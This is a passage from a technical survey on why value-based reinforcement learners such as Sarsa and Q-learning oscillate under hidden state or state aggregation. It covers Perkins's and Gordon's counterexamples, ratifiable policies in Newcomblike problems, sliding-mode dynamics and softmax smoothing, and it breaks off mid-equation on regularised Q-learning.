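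Young and Sutton's oscillating example contains a similar contradiction, also without bootstrapping. The learner estimates 0 for going left and 1 for going right after evaluating the left path, but 3 for left and 2 for right after evaluating the right path.

To solve this, Perkins redefined the value of an action at an observation as the return that follows if the learner takes that action every time the observation occurs in the episode, with rewards discounted from the start of the episode. In the second problem, the learner would then value action 1 at 1 and action 0 at 0 whether it was following "always 0" or "always 1", so it would switch from "always 0" to "always 1" and stay there.

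Perkins proved that, under this definition, a deterministic policy is greedy with respect to its own action values exactly when it is locally optimal, meaning that no change at a single observation would improve it. He conjectured that his learning algorithm always converges to such a policy. A follow-up paper, *Reinforcement Learning for POMDPs based on Action Values and Stochastic Optimization* (Perkins, 2002), proved convergence to locally optimal policies for special cases of a related algorithm.

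Perkins also tested the 2001 algorithm on a maze of 11 squares in which the learner senses only whether the squares to its left and right are open. All 100 memoryless runs had settled on a locally optimal policy by episode 4,551. When he gave the learner a two-state memory, some runs were still switching after 10 million episodes, typically between two or three neighbouring policies of nearly equal value. This switching loses little reward, unlike the switching in his two counterexamples.

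### Gordon's earlier example

Geoffrey Gordon had already reported oscillation in Sarsa in 1996, and Young and Sutton credit him with first observing that ε-greedy Sarsa can oscillate indefinitely. Zhang, Tachet des Combes and Laroche (2022) describe his problem in *On the Convergence of SARSA with Linear Function Approximation*. The learner chooses between an upper and a lower path, and neither choice gives an immediate reward. The next step gives a reward of −2 on the upper path and −1 on the lower path. The learner observes the full state, but its value function stores a single number for the two second-step states, so that number mixes the outcomes of both paths, as in Perkins's first problem.

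In Gordon's problem, however, both paths reach the shared entry in one step. Suppose there is no discounting and ε = 0.1 in the usual sense, so the learner takes its preferred path 95% of the time. If it prefers the lower path, the shared entry and both path estimates would converge to −1.05. If it prefers the upper path, all three would converge to −1.95. Gopalan and Thoppe (2022) point out in *Demystifying Approximate Value-based RL with ε-greedy Exploration* that both sets of limits therefore lie exactly on the boundary where the preferred action changes. In Perkins's problems the estimates favour the other path, but here they end in a tie, which any small fluctuation can break either way.

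Researchers disagree about what happens to the estimates if the step size shrinks over time. Zhang and colleagues, following Gordon, write that a decaying step size only slows the chattering. Gopalan and Thoppe conjecture that the estimates converge to a common value, which can differ from run to run, and that the policy may still keep switching. Perkins's proofs don't settle this kind of question, because they show that the learner's preferred action keeps changing, which is compatible with estimates that converge to a tie.

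Perkins proves his result formally and describes Gordon's argument as not quite a formal proof. He stresses that his second problem improves on Gordon's work by covering every λ at once. Gordon had demonstrated the oscillation at λ = 0 and claimed that similar problems could be built for other values. Gordon's original problem doesn't work unchanged for those values, because any λ above 0 passes some of the actual cost back to the two path estimates and breaks the tie in favour of the lower path. A different problem for each λ would also not have refuted Pendrith's guess, since each problem might still have had its own threshold.

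Perkins notes that his result about hidden state also applies to learners that observe everything but group states together in their value function. In Anderson (2000), Q-learning with a simple neural network oscillates between the optimal policy and a worse one, while a method that adjusts the policy directly, also using a simple network, converges on the optimal policy.

### Jumps at a tie

These proofs require two features of the learner. One is continued exploration. If the learner in the first problem stopped trying the bad route while the route's estimate was still low, that estimate would never rise and the learner could stay on the good route forever. It would have found the right policy by luck, since it could equally have stopped on the bad route.

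The other is a discontinuous choice rule. Under ε-greedy choice with ε = 0.1 in Perkins's sense, the learner takes a given route in either 90% or 10% of episodes and can't hold a share in between. In the first problem the two estimates agree only when the learner takes each route half the time, so it can't settle. Perkins and Precup, in *A Convergent Form of Approximate Policy Iteration*, blame this discontinuity for much of the trouble with value-based methods. A slight change in the estimates can radically change which states the learner visits, and the new visits then produce entirely different estimates.

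Softmax choice has no such jump, and in 2001 Perkins left open whether a similar counterexample exists for it. But he observed that his argument about the first problem applies to any rule that always favours the higher estimate and never stops exploring. On that problem, a softmax learner could therefore settle only where its estimates for the two routes are exactly equal, and it would then take the bad route in half of its episodes. Perkins and Pendrith (2002) showed in *On the Existence of Fixed Points for Q-Learning and Sarsa* that a resting point always exists when the choice rule is continuous, though Perkins and Precup stress that this doesn't establish convergence.

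Zhang and colleagues tested softmax choice, mixed with a small amount of uniform exploration, on Gordon's problem. At a temperature of 0.01 (β = 100), Sarsa still chattered. Softmax at that temperature is smooth but almost greedy, since a gap of 0.05 between two estimates gives the higher one more than 99% of the softmax choices. When they multiplied all the rewards by 0.1, the chattering disappeared. Smaller rewards shrink the gaps between estimates, which for a softmax learner has the same effect as raising the temperature tenfold. Each curve comes from a single run with a constant step size, which keeps the estimates moving randomly even near a stable resting point. The experiment shows that smoothness alone doesn't stop visible chattering, but it doesn't prove that a softmax learner with shrinking steps would fail to converge.

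## Which policies a value-based learner can settle on

Perkins tested each deterministic policy in his two problems, and each failed because a different action had a higher value once the values were learned under that policy. A policy passes this test, and is called ratifiable, if every action it takes is best according to the values that hold under it. The test also applies to policies that choose actions at random, and in some problems only a random policy passes.

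*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) proves general results about ratifiable policies for a learner that observes the whole state, but whose rewards and transitions depend on its policy as well as on the action it takes. In one example, if a self-driving car chose between careful and aggressive driving at random each day, other drivers would treat it the same way whichever it chose, and careful driving would probably look better. Once drivers know that the car is always careful, they may cut it off more often, which makes careful driving slower and less safe than it seemed when the car chose at random.

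### Rewards that depend on the policy

A Newcomblike decision process is an MDP whose rewards and transitions also depend on the policy π. Most of the examples have a single state and a discount factor of 0, so the value of an action under π is its expected immediate reward.

The name comes from Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A person can take either an opaque box or both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. A predictor has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if it expected the person to leave the transparent one. In the version Bell and colleagues use, the predictor responds to the learner's probabilities and the payoffs are smaller. If the learner takes one box with probability *p*, taking one box is worth 10*p* and taking both is worth 5 + 10*p*.

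Taking both boxes is worth 5 more at every *p*, so the only ratifiable policy is to always take both, which earns 5. But a policy's expected reward is 5 + 5*p*, so the best policy is to always take one box, which earns 10.

In Death in Damascus, a problem from Gibbard and Harper (1976), a man can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. Death has predicted the man's policy and is already waiting in one of the cities. If the man stays with probability *p*, staying is worth 10(1 − *p*) and fleeing is worth 10*p*. These values are equal only at *p* = 1/2, so an even split is the only ratifiable policy. It is also the best policy, since it earns 5 and both deterministic policies earn 0.

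A problem can have several ratifiable policies that earn different expected rewards. Suppose the learner plays a coordination game against an opponent that draws its action from the learner's policy. Each player gets 2 if both choose *a*, 1 if both choose *b*, and nothing if they differ. Always choosing *a* is ratifiable and earns 2. Always choosing *b* is also ratifiable, because *a* earns nothing against an opponent that never plays it, but this policy earns only 1. Choosing *a* with probability 1/3 is ratifiable too, because both actions then have an expected reward of 2/3.

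The term "ratifiable" comes from philosophical decision theory. Ratificationists hold, roughly, that a decision is irrational if, once someone has made it, a different act would have higher expected utility than the one it selects. Bell and colleagues treat the policy as the decision and the action drawn from it as the act. Philosophers disagree about whether rational agents should make only ratifiable decisions, but because of how a value-based learner learns, it can settle only on a ratifiable policy.

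### Why settling requires ratifiability

The theorem has two assumptions. First, the learner becomes greedy in the limit, so the probability that it takes an action with a clearly lower estimated value falls to zero. Second, its estimates become accurate in the limit, meaning that if its policy converges, its estimates converge to the true values under the limiting policy. If such a learner's policy converges, the limit is ratifiable in every state that the learner visits infinitely often.

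Suppose the limit policy sometimes takes an action that is worse than the best one by δ. Since the estimates converge to the true values, the estimate for the worse action eventually stays at least δ/2 below the highest estimate. A learner that becomes greedy then takes the worse action with a probability that falls to zero, so the limit policy can't include that action.

The second assumption holds for tabular Q-learning and Sarsa if rewards and transitions vary continuously with the policy, the learner tries every action in every state infinitely often, and the step sizes shrink in the usual way. It may not hold for a neural network. A learner with a constant ε never becomes fully greedy, so the theorem doesn't apply to it, but Perkins's argument does.

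If the learner stops exploring, the condition is weaker. Its estimates need to be accurate only for the actions it keeps taking, so those actions must have equal values under the limit policy, but the actions it has dropped can have higher values. Bell and colleagues call such a policy weakly ratifiable. Every deterministic policy qualifies, including taking one box in Newcomb's problem, so a learner that stopped exploring at the right moment could keep earning 10.

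Some optimal policies fail even this weaker condition. In one example, both actions get the same penalty of $100(p - 1/2)^2$, where *p* is the probability of the first action, and the first action also gets a bonus of 1. The best policy takes the first action 50.5% of the time and earns about 0.50. But the first action is worth 1 more than the second at every *p*, so a learner that keeps exploring can settle only on the policy that always takes the first action, which earns −24.

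### When a ratifiable policy exists

Bell and colleagues proved that at least one ratifiable policy exists whenever rewards and transitions vary continuously with the policy. Freezing the rewards and transitions at the values they have under a policy π gives an ordinary MDP with one or more optimal policies. Each π therefore has a corresponding set of optimal policies, and π is ratifiable if it belongs to its own set. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that some policy does, because any mixture of optimal policies is also optimal and the sets vary with π in a suitably continuous way.

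Without continuity, a ratifiable policy may not exist. Suppose Death always goes to the city where the man is more likely to be, and to Damascus if the odds are even. If the man stays with a probability of at least 1/2, fleeing is strictly better, so he should never stay. If he stays with a lower probability, staying is strictly better, so he should always stay.

### Ratifiable policies that the learner can't reach

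An ε-greedy learner whose exploration fades but never stops cannot converge in the original Death in Damascus, because the only ratifiable policy is an even split and such a learner always gives most of the probability to one action. A softmax learner can choose any split. If its temperature (1/β) falls slowly towards zero, it can keep exploring while becoming greedy in the limit, so it might seem able to reach any ratifiable policy.

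Bell and colleagues constructed a counterexample, the Repellor Problem. It has three actions, and the expected reward of action $a_i$ is

$$\pi(a_{i+1}) + 4\cdot 13^3\,\pi(a_i)\prod_j\Big(\pi(a_j)-\tfrac14\Big),$$

where $a_4$ means $a_1$ and the second term applies only when all three probabilities are at least 1/4. The first term pays each action according to how often the learner takes the next one. The second is a bonus that grows with how often the learner takes the action itself.

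The only ratifiable policy takes each action a third of the time. Suppose the learner is close to it, with probabilities of 34%, 33% and 33%. The expected rewards are then about 2.05, 2.00 and 2.01. The action it takes slightly too often has the highest reward, so the learner takes it even more often and moves away from the even split. Once any probability drops below 1/4, the bonus disappears and only the first term remains. Always taking $a_1$ then makes $a_3$ best, always taking $a_3$ makes $a_2$ best, and always taking $a_2$ makes $a_1$ best, so the learner can't settle on a single action either.

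In Death in Damascus, by contrast, deviations correct themselves. If the man stays slightly too often, fleeing becomes more valuable.

Bell and colleagues proved that in the Repellor Problem the policy fails to converge with probability 1. The proof assumes that the learner explores infinitely often, uses the same step size for all actions, and becomes increasingly sensitive to small gaps between its estimates, as a softmax learner does when its temperature falls to zero. It also assumes that the rewards are random enough to prevent exact ties. The result doesn't cover a softmax learner with a fixed temperature. If that temperature is high, the choice probabilities respond only weakly to the estimates, so the pull away from the even split can be too weak to prevent convergence.

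### Two experiments with softmax learners

In many problems, softmax learners converge if they cool slowly enough. Bell and colleagues tested this with Asymmetric Death in Damascus, in which meeting Death in Aleppo gives a reward of 5 instead of 0. If the man flees with probability *p*, fleeing is worth 10 − 5*p* and staying is worth 10*p*. The two are equal at *p* = 2/3, which is the only ratifiable policy and also the best one, with an expected reward of about 6.67. The asymmetry also makes it easier to distinguish convergence from nearly random choice, which would put the probability of fleeing near 1/2.

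They set the temperature at step *n* to $n^{-c}$ and varied the exponent *c*, where a larger *c* means faster cooling. They counted a run as a success if the estimate for Aleppo was at least 5.5 after 5,000 steps. This threshold separates the ratifiable policy from always going to Aleppo, which earns 5. They ran 20,000 runs at each multiple of 0.025, and 510,000 runs at each multiple of 0.005 between 0.5 and 0.55, where the curve of success rates has a kink. The learner converged reliably when cooling was slow enough. After 5,000 steps, the temperature is about 0.08 at *c* = 0.3, the exponent in the single run they plotted, and about 0.014 at *c* = 0.5.

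The second experiment used loss-averse rock-paper-scissors. The opponent chooses each move with the same probability as the learner, and the learner gets 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −10 for a loss. The only ratifiable policy is to play each move a third of the time, which earns −3 on average, the lowest average of any policy. Always playing rock would produce only draws and earn 0, but it isn't ratifiable because paper would then look better.

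The even split also appears to be unstable. If the learner plays rock 34% of the time and the other moves 33% each, rock is worth −2.97, paper −2.96 and scissors −3.07. Playing rock slightly more often makes scissors the lowest-valued move, so the learner shifts further from the even split. Bell and colleagues conjecture that slowly cooled softmax learners never converge in this game. Their evidence is five runs with a temperature of 1/log *t* at step *t*, which are consistent with the conjecture but can't establish what happens in the limit.

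### When only the action frequencies settle

A learner that keeps switching policies may still take each action a steady share of the time in the long run. Bell and colleagues derived conditions on these shares for single-state problems and learners whose exploration fades to zero. If two actions both keep a positive share, always taking one must earn the same reward as always taking the other. Neither action can be strictly better than every alternative under the policy of always taking it, because the learner would eventually stay with that action.

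In the original Death in Damascus, both cities satisfy these conditions, since always staying and always fleeing both earn 0. In the asymmetric version, always fleeing to Aleppo earns 5 and always staying in Damascus earns 0, so the two actions can't both keep a positive share of the learner's choices. An ε-greedy learner that averages all past rewards would mostly go to Aleppo and value it at about 5. Whenever it explored Damascus it would usually get 10, which would eventually make Damascus look better. It would then switch to Damascus, get 0 repeatedly, and switch back. Its estimate for Damascus can stay near 5 only if the 10s and the 0s are about equally common. It therefore visits Damascus about twice as often as it explores it, and the share of all its choices that are visits to Damascus shrinks towards zero as exploration fades. The policy would keep switching forever, but the learner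 would nearly always go to Aleppo.

Even the frequencies may never settle. In five runs of loss-averse rock-paper-scissors with ε = 0.01, the learner cycled through the three moves, and the cycles grew longer over time. Bell and colleagues believe the frequencies never converge but have not proved it.

### The switching problem as Death in Damascus

The two-state switching problem of Singh and colleagues has the same structure as Death in Damascus. Taking A always leaves the world in state *b*, where A is the wrong action. The long-run share of time in which A doesn't fit is therefore equal to the probability of choosing A, written π(A). The expected immediate payoff of A is

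$$(1-\pi(A))\cdot 1 + \pi(A)\cdot(-1) = 1 - 2\pi(A),$$

and the payoff of B is 2π(A) − 1. Dividing the rewards in Death in Damascus by 5 and subtracting 1 gives exactly these payoffs, with A as staying and B as fleeing. The hidden state takes the place of Death. No predictor is necessary, because the hidden state depends on the learner's last action, and that action was itself drawn from the learner's policy.

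The even split is again the only ratifiable policy. It earns an average of 0 per step, compared with −1 for always taking A or always taking B. An ε-greedy learner can't hold an even split, so it keeps switching.

The same translation works for other problems with hidden state. Averaging the rewards and transitions over the occupancy distribution gives the invented MDP that Singh and colleagues derived for a fixed behaviour policy. This distribution depends on the policy, so the MDPs for all policies together form a Newcomblike decision process whose states are the observations.

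Bell and colleagues left partial observability to later work, and their proofs don't carry over automatically. In their setting, rewards respond immediately to the current policy. With hidden state, the present situation reflects actions the learner took under earlier policies, so the translation is accurate only if the policy changes slowly relative to how long the hidden state takes to settle. In the switching problem, the hidden state settles in a single step. If an action's effects lasted thousands of steps, the learner could change its policy several times before the occupancy distribution settled.

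Continuity can also fail when a policy never reaches some observation, because the occupancy distribution there is undefined. Even two policies that do reach it, but only rarely, may do so through quite different hidden states. Continued exploration avoids this problem if it keeps every observation reachable.

Whether a policy is ratifiable also depends on which values the learner estimates. In Perkins's first problem, always taking the good route is ratifiable if the learner uses full returns. With one-step bootstrapping, only an even split between the routes is ratifiable, and its average return is −0.045, against 0.81 for the good route. In his second problem, the ratifiable policy is much better. If his two limits are set equal, the ratifiable policy at λ = 0 takes action 0 a third of the time, which is the best memoryless policy. At λ = 1, the ratifiable policy takes action 0 about 37%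 of the time and earns almost as much.

### Resting points under partial observability

Perkins and Pendrith proved that Q-learning and Sarsa have a fixed point in episodic problems with hidden state if the learner's choice rule is continuous. A fixed point is a set of estimates that stays unchanged on average while the learner acts on it. For softmax at a positive temperature, the corresponding policy is only approximately ratifiable, because the learner still gives some probability to lower-valued actions.

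Their example shows how such a point can fail to exist under ε-greedy choice. The learner repeatedly chooses between two routes. The good route takes three steps and ends with a reward of +1. The bad route takes two steps and gives a reward of +0.1 on the first and −1 on the second. The last step looks the same to the learner on both routes, so the two last steps share an entry in the value table.

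Paul Crook calculated the Q-learning limits for this example with γ = 0.9 in his 2006 doctoral thesis, which includes his earlier navigation work with Hayes. The limits follow the pattern of Perkins's first problem.

| Behaviour | Limit for the good route | Limit for the bad route |
|---|---|---|
| Good route 99% of the time | 4.56 | 5.17 |
| Bad route 99% of the time | −2.93 | −3.15 |

The two limits are equal when the learner takes the good route about 35% of the time. At any temperature, a softmax learner's fixed point lies between this split and an even one, so it always favours the bad route. This matches Crook's report that Perkins and Pendrith saw the softmax learner settle on the worse of the two policies, while the ε-greedy learner kept switching but spent most of its time on the better one.

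Crook also worked out what happens if the learner explores for a while and then becomes completely greedy. Suppose it stops exploring when its estimates are 4.56 for the good route and 5.17 for the bad one. It takes the bad route, whose estimate falls towards its true value of −4.21. When that estimate drops below 4.56, the learner switches to the good route, whose estimate falls towards its true value of 2.99. The learner keeps switching to whichever route has the higher estimate until the good route's estimate reaches 2.99. By then the bad route's estimate is just below 2.99 and is no longer updated, so the learner takes the good route from then on.

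The final policy is only weakly ratifiable, because renewed exploration would make the bad route look better again. The outcome also depends on the starting estimates. If the good route's estimate had been below −4.21 when exploration stopped, the learner could have stayed on the bad route.

Perkins and Precup proved convergence as well as existence, but for a related method that estimates values as a weighted sum of features in fully observed MDPs. The learner repeatedly evaluates its current policy completely with Sarsa and then updates the policy. They assume that every action has at least a fixed minimum probability and that the policy changes by no more than a constant *c* times the change in the value estimates. If *c* is small enough, each round brings any two policies closer together, so the method converges to the same policy from every start. They also constructed an example in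 which the method fails to converge because *c* is too large.

The safe value of *c* depends on details of the problem that the learner usually doesn't know, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that the final policy will be good. A small *c* can reduce reward, because even a learner that has correctly found one action to be much better can't choose it much more often. Hidden state can also make a resting point poor even when a good policy is available. In *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability*, Gözel (2026) calculated such a resting point for a learner that adjusts its policy directly with the help of value estimates. The cost at that point was 35% higher than under the best memoryless policy.

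## How estimates move when no policy is stable

An ε-greedy learner in the two-state switching problem has no stable policy, but its estimates still move predictably. Most of the theory about this movement concerns learners that observe the whole state and approximate their value function, but it also applies to hidden state because an aliased table is a simple kind of approximation.

### Aliasing as state aggregation

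Linear function approximation replaces the value table with a weighted sum of features, φ(*s*,*a*), which are numbers that describe each state and action:

$$Q(s,a) = \phi(s,a)^\top \theta.$$

Learning adjusts the weights θ. Suppose each combination of observation and action has its own feature, equal to 1 for the current combination and 0 otherwise. The weighted sum of features is then a single entry of θ, and two states with the same observation share that entry for each action. This is state aggregation, which is exactly what an aliased table does. In the switching problem, θ has two entries, *Q*(A) and *Q*(B). Wagner's *A reinterpretation of the policy oscillation phenomenon in approximate policy iteration* treats hidden-state examples from Perkins and Gordon as aggregation in the same way. Noisy sensors can also be treated this way if the "state" includes the current sensor reading.

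Bertsekas (2011) notes that policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy and switching to the greedy one, always settles when it uses his aggregation method. In that method, the designer decides in advance how much each merged state counts. A learner that gathers its own experience instead weights the hidden states by how often it visits them, so the weights change with its policy and it can still oscillate.

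### A different pull in each region

Gopalan and Thoppe divide the space of possible weights into regions, one for each greedy policy. Inside a region the ranking of the actions is constant, so the ε-greedy behaviour and the occupancy distribution are constant too. The average update is then

$$b_{\pi} - A_{\pi}\theta,$$

where the vector $b_\pi$ and the matrix $A_\pi$ depend only on the region's policy. This update pulls the weights towards one point, $A_\pi^{-1}b_\pi$, which Gopalan and Thoppe call the region's landmark. If the landmark lies inside its own region, the learner can settle there. If it lies outside, the learner heads for it, crosses a boundary on the way, and comes under a different pull.

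In the switching problem, let the discount factor be 0 and let the learner take its preferred action 90% of the time. While A ranks first, A earns −0.8 on average and B earns +0.8, so the estimates move toward the landmark *Q*(A) = −0.8, *Q*(B) = 0.8, where B ranks first. While B ranks first, they move toward the landmark *Q*(A) = 0.8, *Q*(B) = −0.8, where A ranks first. Both movements lead to the line *Q*(A) = *Q*(B), so the estimates zigzag across it.

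They also drift along it. Suppose both estimates are close to *x*. The preferred action gets 90% of the updates, which pull its estimate towards −0.8, and the other action gets 10%, which pull towards +0.8. By symmetry each action is the preferred one half the time, so the average movement of either estimate is proportional to

$$\tfrac12\big[0.9(-0.8-x) + 0.1(0.8-x)\big] = \tfrac12(-0.64-x).$$

The two estimates move in what is called a sliding mode, along the line where they are equal, until both reach −0.64. They stop there because the updates under the two policies cancel, although that point is not a fixed point of either policy's updates alone.

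The usual way to analyse a learning rule is to replace its many small noisy steps with smooth motion described by a differential equation. This fails at a boundary where the direction of motion changes abruptly. Gopalan and Thoppe illustrate the problem with a number that moves left when it is positive and right when it is zero or negative. With shrinking steps the number converges to 0, even though the rule moves it right whenever it is exactly there. They instead use a differential inclusion, which permits several directions of motion at the same point. On a boundary it permits any weighted average of the directions on either side, and at 0 one of those averages is no motion.

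By their theorem, the estimates of Q-learning and Sarsa converge with probability 1 to a set within which this averaged motion can continue forever. The set can be a landmark or a sliding-mode point, and the theorem doesn't rule out a loop. The theorem requires the usual step sizes, non-redundant features, and ε-greedy policies that each have a single long-run distribution covering every state. For Q-learning, the estimates must also stay bounded, which an aliased table guarantees.

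The most restrictive assumption is that each update uses a state drawn from the long-run distribution of the current policy, as if the learner had been following that policy forever. Zhang and colleagues object that such samples are hard to obtain when the policy changes at every step.

Jumps in the pull don't cause oscillation by themselves. Gopalan and Thoppe prove that the pull also jumps at every boundary in tabular Q-learning with full state observation, but there the pull in each region shrinks the largest error relative to $q_*$. The estimates therefore approach $q_*$ no matter how often they cross between regions.

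### Three runs from one starting point

Gopalan and Thoppe use a small version of DQN, the deep Q-network that learned to play Atari games, to show how much can depend on chance. Like DQN, their learner trains on samples from a replay buffer of recent experience and computes its targets from an older copy of its estimates, but it has two weights instead of a neural network. The environment has two states and two actions, with γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.05. The features can represent $q_*$ perfectly, and all three runs start from the same weights, whose greedy policy is already optimal.

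One run converged to the optimal policy, another converged to a worse policy, and the third ended up switching between two other suboptimal policies. The four regions, one for each deterministic policy, explain all three outcomes. The optimal policy and one suboptimal policy have landmarks inside their own regions, and there is a sliding-mode point on the boundary between the other two regions. The step size at iteration *n* was 2/*n*, so the earliest updates were large enough for a few unlucky samples to move the weights into another region.

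This learner observes the full state, so the runs don't test the effect of hidden state. They do rule out two common explanations for this kind of failure: features that are too limited and a poor starting policy.

The arrangement of landmarks depends on the algorithm and ε. In another two-state example, Gopalan and Thoppe found that Sarsa slides to a point on a boundary, while Q-learning with the same features goes to a landmark. *Understanding the theoretical properties of projected Bellman equation* (Lim and Lee, 2025) gives an example in which Q-learning has either no resting point or several, depending on ε. In a second example, raising ε creates a resting point whose greedy policy is optimal, but Q-learning can't converge to it.

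### Why Sarsa's estimates stay in a bounded region

A learner that keeps changing direction might, in principle, drift away without limit. In 2000, Gordon, in *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation Converges to a Region*, proved that one-step Sarsa with linear features can't do this. His version changes its policy only between episodes. Within an episode it is simply TD(0) evaluating one policy π, and the average change in the weights *w* is

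$$-\alpha A_\pi (w - w_\pi),$$

where $w_\pi$ is the landmark for π. If the policy never changed, *w* would converge to $w_\pi$.

Now choose any fixed point *u* as a centre. For small steps, the update brings *w* closer to *u* on average whenever $(w-u)^\top A_\pi (w-w_\pi)$ is positive. That quantity is at least

$$\rho\,\lVert w-w_\pi\rVert^2 - \lVert w_\pi-u\rVert\,\lVert A_\pi\rVert\,\lVert w-w_\pi\rVert,$$

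where ρ is a positive number that measures the weakest pull in any direction. The first term grows with the square of the distance and the second only in proportion to it, so the first is larger when *w* is far enough away. There are only finitely many ε-greedy policies, so one ball around *u* can be large enough for all of them. Outside that ball every policy's update leads back towards it, and the order in which the learner switches policies makes no difference.

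The argument doesn't extend to Q-learning, whose weights can diverge with linear features. Estimates in an aliased table stay bounded anyway, so the theorem matters most for learners with richer features. Gordon says the bound is too loose to give much reason to think the estimates are useful. He suggests that a much tighter one may be possible if few policies are greedy after the early stages of learning.

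### Estimates that settle while the policy keeps switching

With a constant learning rate, the estimates in the switching problem keep jittering around the line where they are equal. If the learning rate shrinks in the usual way, the jitter fades, but the top-ranked action keeps switching. Whichever action ranks first, the estimates move toward a point on the other side of the line, where the other action ranks first. Because the step sizes add up to infinity, the estimates always cross the line eventually, however small each step has become.

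With a learning rate of 1/*n*, an update after a million steps changes an estimate by at most two millionths. But if that change reverses the ranking, the probability of choosing A still jumps between 90% and 10%. A flat plot of the estimates is therefore poor evidence that the policy has settled.

### When switching earns more than a fixed action

At the sliding-mode point, both estimates are −0.64, which is also the average reward from keeping either 90/10 policy forever. This analysis shows no gain from switching because it assumes that the hidden state adjusts to each new policy immediately. In the real problem, the learner's last action determines the hidden state, so the first B after a series of A's always earns +1.

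To see the difference, suppose the discount factor is 0, the learning rate is 0.5 and there is no exploration. Each update then moves an estimate halfway to the latest reward. The world starts in state *a*, with *Q*(A) = 0.2 and *Q*(B) = 0.

| Step | Hidden state | Action | Reward | *Q*(A) afterwards | *Q*(B) afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *a* | A | +1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 2 | *b* | A | −1 | −0.2 | 0 |
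| 3 | *b* | B | +1 | −0.2 | 0.5 |
| 4 | *a* | B | −1 | −0.2 | −0.25 |
| 5 | *a* | A | +1 | 0.4 | −0.25 |
| 6 | *b* | A | −1 | −0.3 | −0.25 |
| 7 | *b* | B | +1 | −0.3 | 0.375 |
| 8 | *a* | B | −1 | −0.3 | −0.3125 |

The learner repeats A, A, B, B forever and earns an average reward of 0 per step. Always taking A, or always taking B, succeeds at most once and then earns −1 on every step. The oscillating learner does as well as choosing A and B with equal probability, which is the best fixed memoryless policy.

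The learner earns more when it switches actions quickly. A run of *n* identical actions contains one success and *n* − 1 failures, for an average reward of (2 − *n*)/*n*. If the starting estimates are swapped, so that *Q*(A) = 0 and *Q*(B) = 0.2, the same learner settles into the repeating cycle A, A, A, B, B, B and averages −1/3. A learner that held each action for 1,000 steps would average −0.998, barely better than never switching.

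Policy iteration has a tighter worst-case bound when its policies settle than when they keep changing. Bertsekas compares the two cases, assuming every evaluation is accurate to within δ. The final policy's loss relative to the optimum is at most 2γδ/(1 − γ) if the policies settle, but the bound rises to 2γδ/(1 − γ)² if they don't. At γ = 0.9, these bounds are 18δ and 180δ. Bertsekas adds that the second is usually pessimistic in practice. Both also require accurate evaluation in every state, which a table can't provide when it merges states with very different values.

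### Oscillation as overshooting

Wagner explains oscillation by comparing greedy learners with actor-critic methods. An actor-critic method stores its policy separately from its value estimates and shifts the policy towards actions with higher estimated values. In the version Wagner uses, the policy is a softmax over a score for each action, and each update adds to each score the step size times that action's estimated advantage. As the step size grows towards infinity, the update approaches a greedy update, which puts all the probability on the highest-valued action.

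Infinitely long steps do no harm when the learner sees the state and represents its values exactly. Some deterministic policy is then optimal, and a softmax policy becomes deterministic only when its scores are infinitely far apart, so no step can overshoot it. When state is hidden, the attractor can be a random policy whose scores differ by finite amounts, and a long step overshoots it.

In the switching problem, if the learner takes A with probability *p*, its estimate for A minus its estimate for B is 2 − 4*p*. An actor-critic step adds the step size times this difference to the log-odds of A. With a step size of 1, a learner that takes A 73% of the time moves to 52% and then to almost exactly 50%. With a step size of 10, it goes from 73% to below 0.1%, then to above 99.9%, and keeps alternating between the two.

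Wagner also tested whether oscillation explains a well-known failure in Tetris, where greedy policy iteration with a standard set of features improved very quickly and then got much worse. Other researchers had taken this as a sign of oscillation. Softening the greedy choice by a suitable amount prevented the decline in Wagner's runs. But Wagner also found that the equations for the value estimates had become numerically unstable, and concluded that this instability, perhaps combined with too little exploration, was the more likely cause. A sudden loss of performance is therefore weak evidence of policy oscillation, even if softening the greedy choice prevents it.

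### What smoother choices guarantee and what they cost

A learner can also avoid overshooting by making its choices less sensitive to its estimates. Perkins and Pendrith showed that a continuous choice rule guarantees that a resting point exists under partial observability, and Perkins and Precup proved that their method converges to a single policy if the rule is smooth enough. Since aliasing is a form of aggregation, the second theorem also applies to aliased tables, provided that every hidden state is reachable under every policy.

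In the switching problem, the threshold is easy to calculate. Suppose the learner evaluates its policy fully with Sarsa and then adopts the softmax policy for the new estimates:

$$p \leftarrow \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(2-4p)}}.$$

Near the even split, each round multiplies the deviation from 50% by about −β. If β is below 1, the deviation shrinks and the learner settles on the even split. If β is above 1, the deviation grows until the learner alternates between two lopsided policies.

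The drawback appears at other observations, because a learner normally uses the same β everywhere, including where it can see everything it needs. The last column shows how often the learner chooses the better of two actions when it knows that action is worth 1 more.

| β | Policy in the switching problem | Share for an action worth 1 more |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Settles at 50% A | 62% |
| 0.9 | Settles at 50% A | 71% |
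| 1.5 | Alternates between 93% and 7% A | 82% |
| 2 | Alternates between 98% and 2% A | 88% |
| 5 | Alternates between nearly 100% and nearly 0% A | 99% |

At β = 0.9 the learner is stable, but it loses about 0.29 of reward at every such easy decision. Perkins and Precup suggest starting with a sensitive rule and reducing the sensitivity only if successive policies fail to get closer together. Another option is to change the policy after each small update instead of waiting for a full evaluation. In the switching problem, the learner then moves toward the even split at any β if the steps are small enough. Learning is slower, and at a high β even small random errors in the estimates can swing the policy widely. Neither approach ensures that the learner settles on a good policy, as Perkins's first problem showed.

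Zhang and colleagues studied Sarsa with a smooth policy that changes at every step. Earlier proofs that such a learner converges to a single point required the policy to respond very weakly to the estimates. Zhang and colleagues note that a softmax policy with bounded weights meets this requirement only if it is close to uniformly random. Their own theorem allows a more sensitive policy if the rewards are small enough. They also add a projection, which pulls the weights back whenever they leave a chosen ball. The weights' average distance from a particular point then falls to within a fixed radius, which can be much smaller than the ball's, but it may not fall to zero. Small rewards act like a small β, so this condition also limits how strongly a softmax learner can favor the actions it estimates to be best. The theorem doesn't establish how good the resulting policies are, which Richard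 Sutton had listed among the field's open problems in 1999.

### Regularised Q-learning

Regularisation adds a term to the reward that favours certain policies, often more random ones. Sinha, Geist and Mahajan (2025), in *Convergence of regularized agent-state-based Q-learning in POMDPs*, analyse Q-learning with such a term for a learner whose agent state may leave out relevant facts. In the most common version, which rewards randomness, the maximum in the Q-learning target becomes

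$$\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q(z',a')},$$

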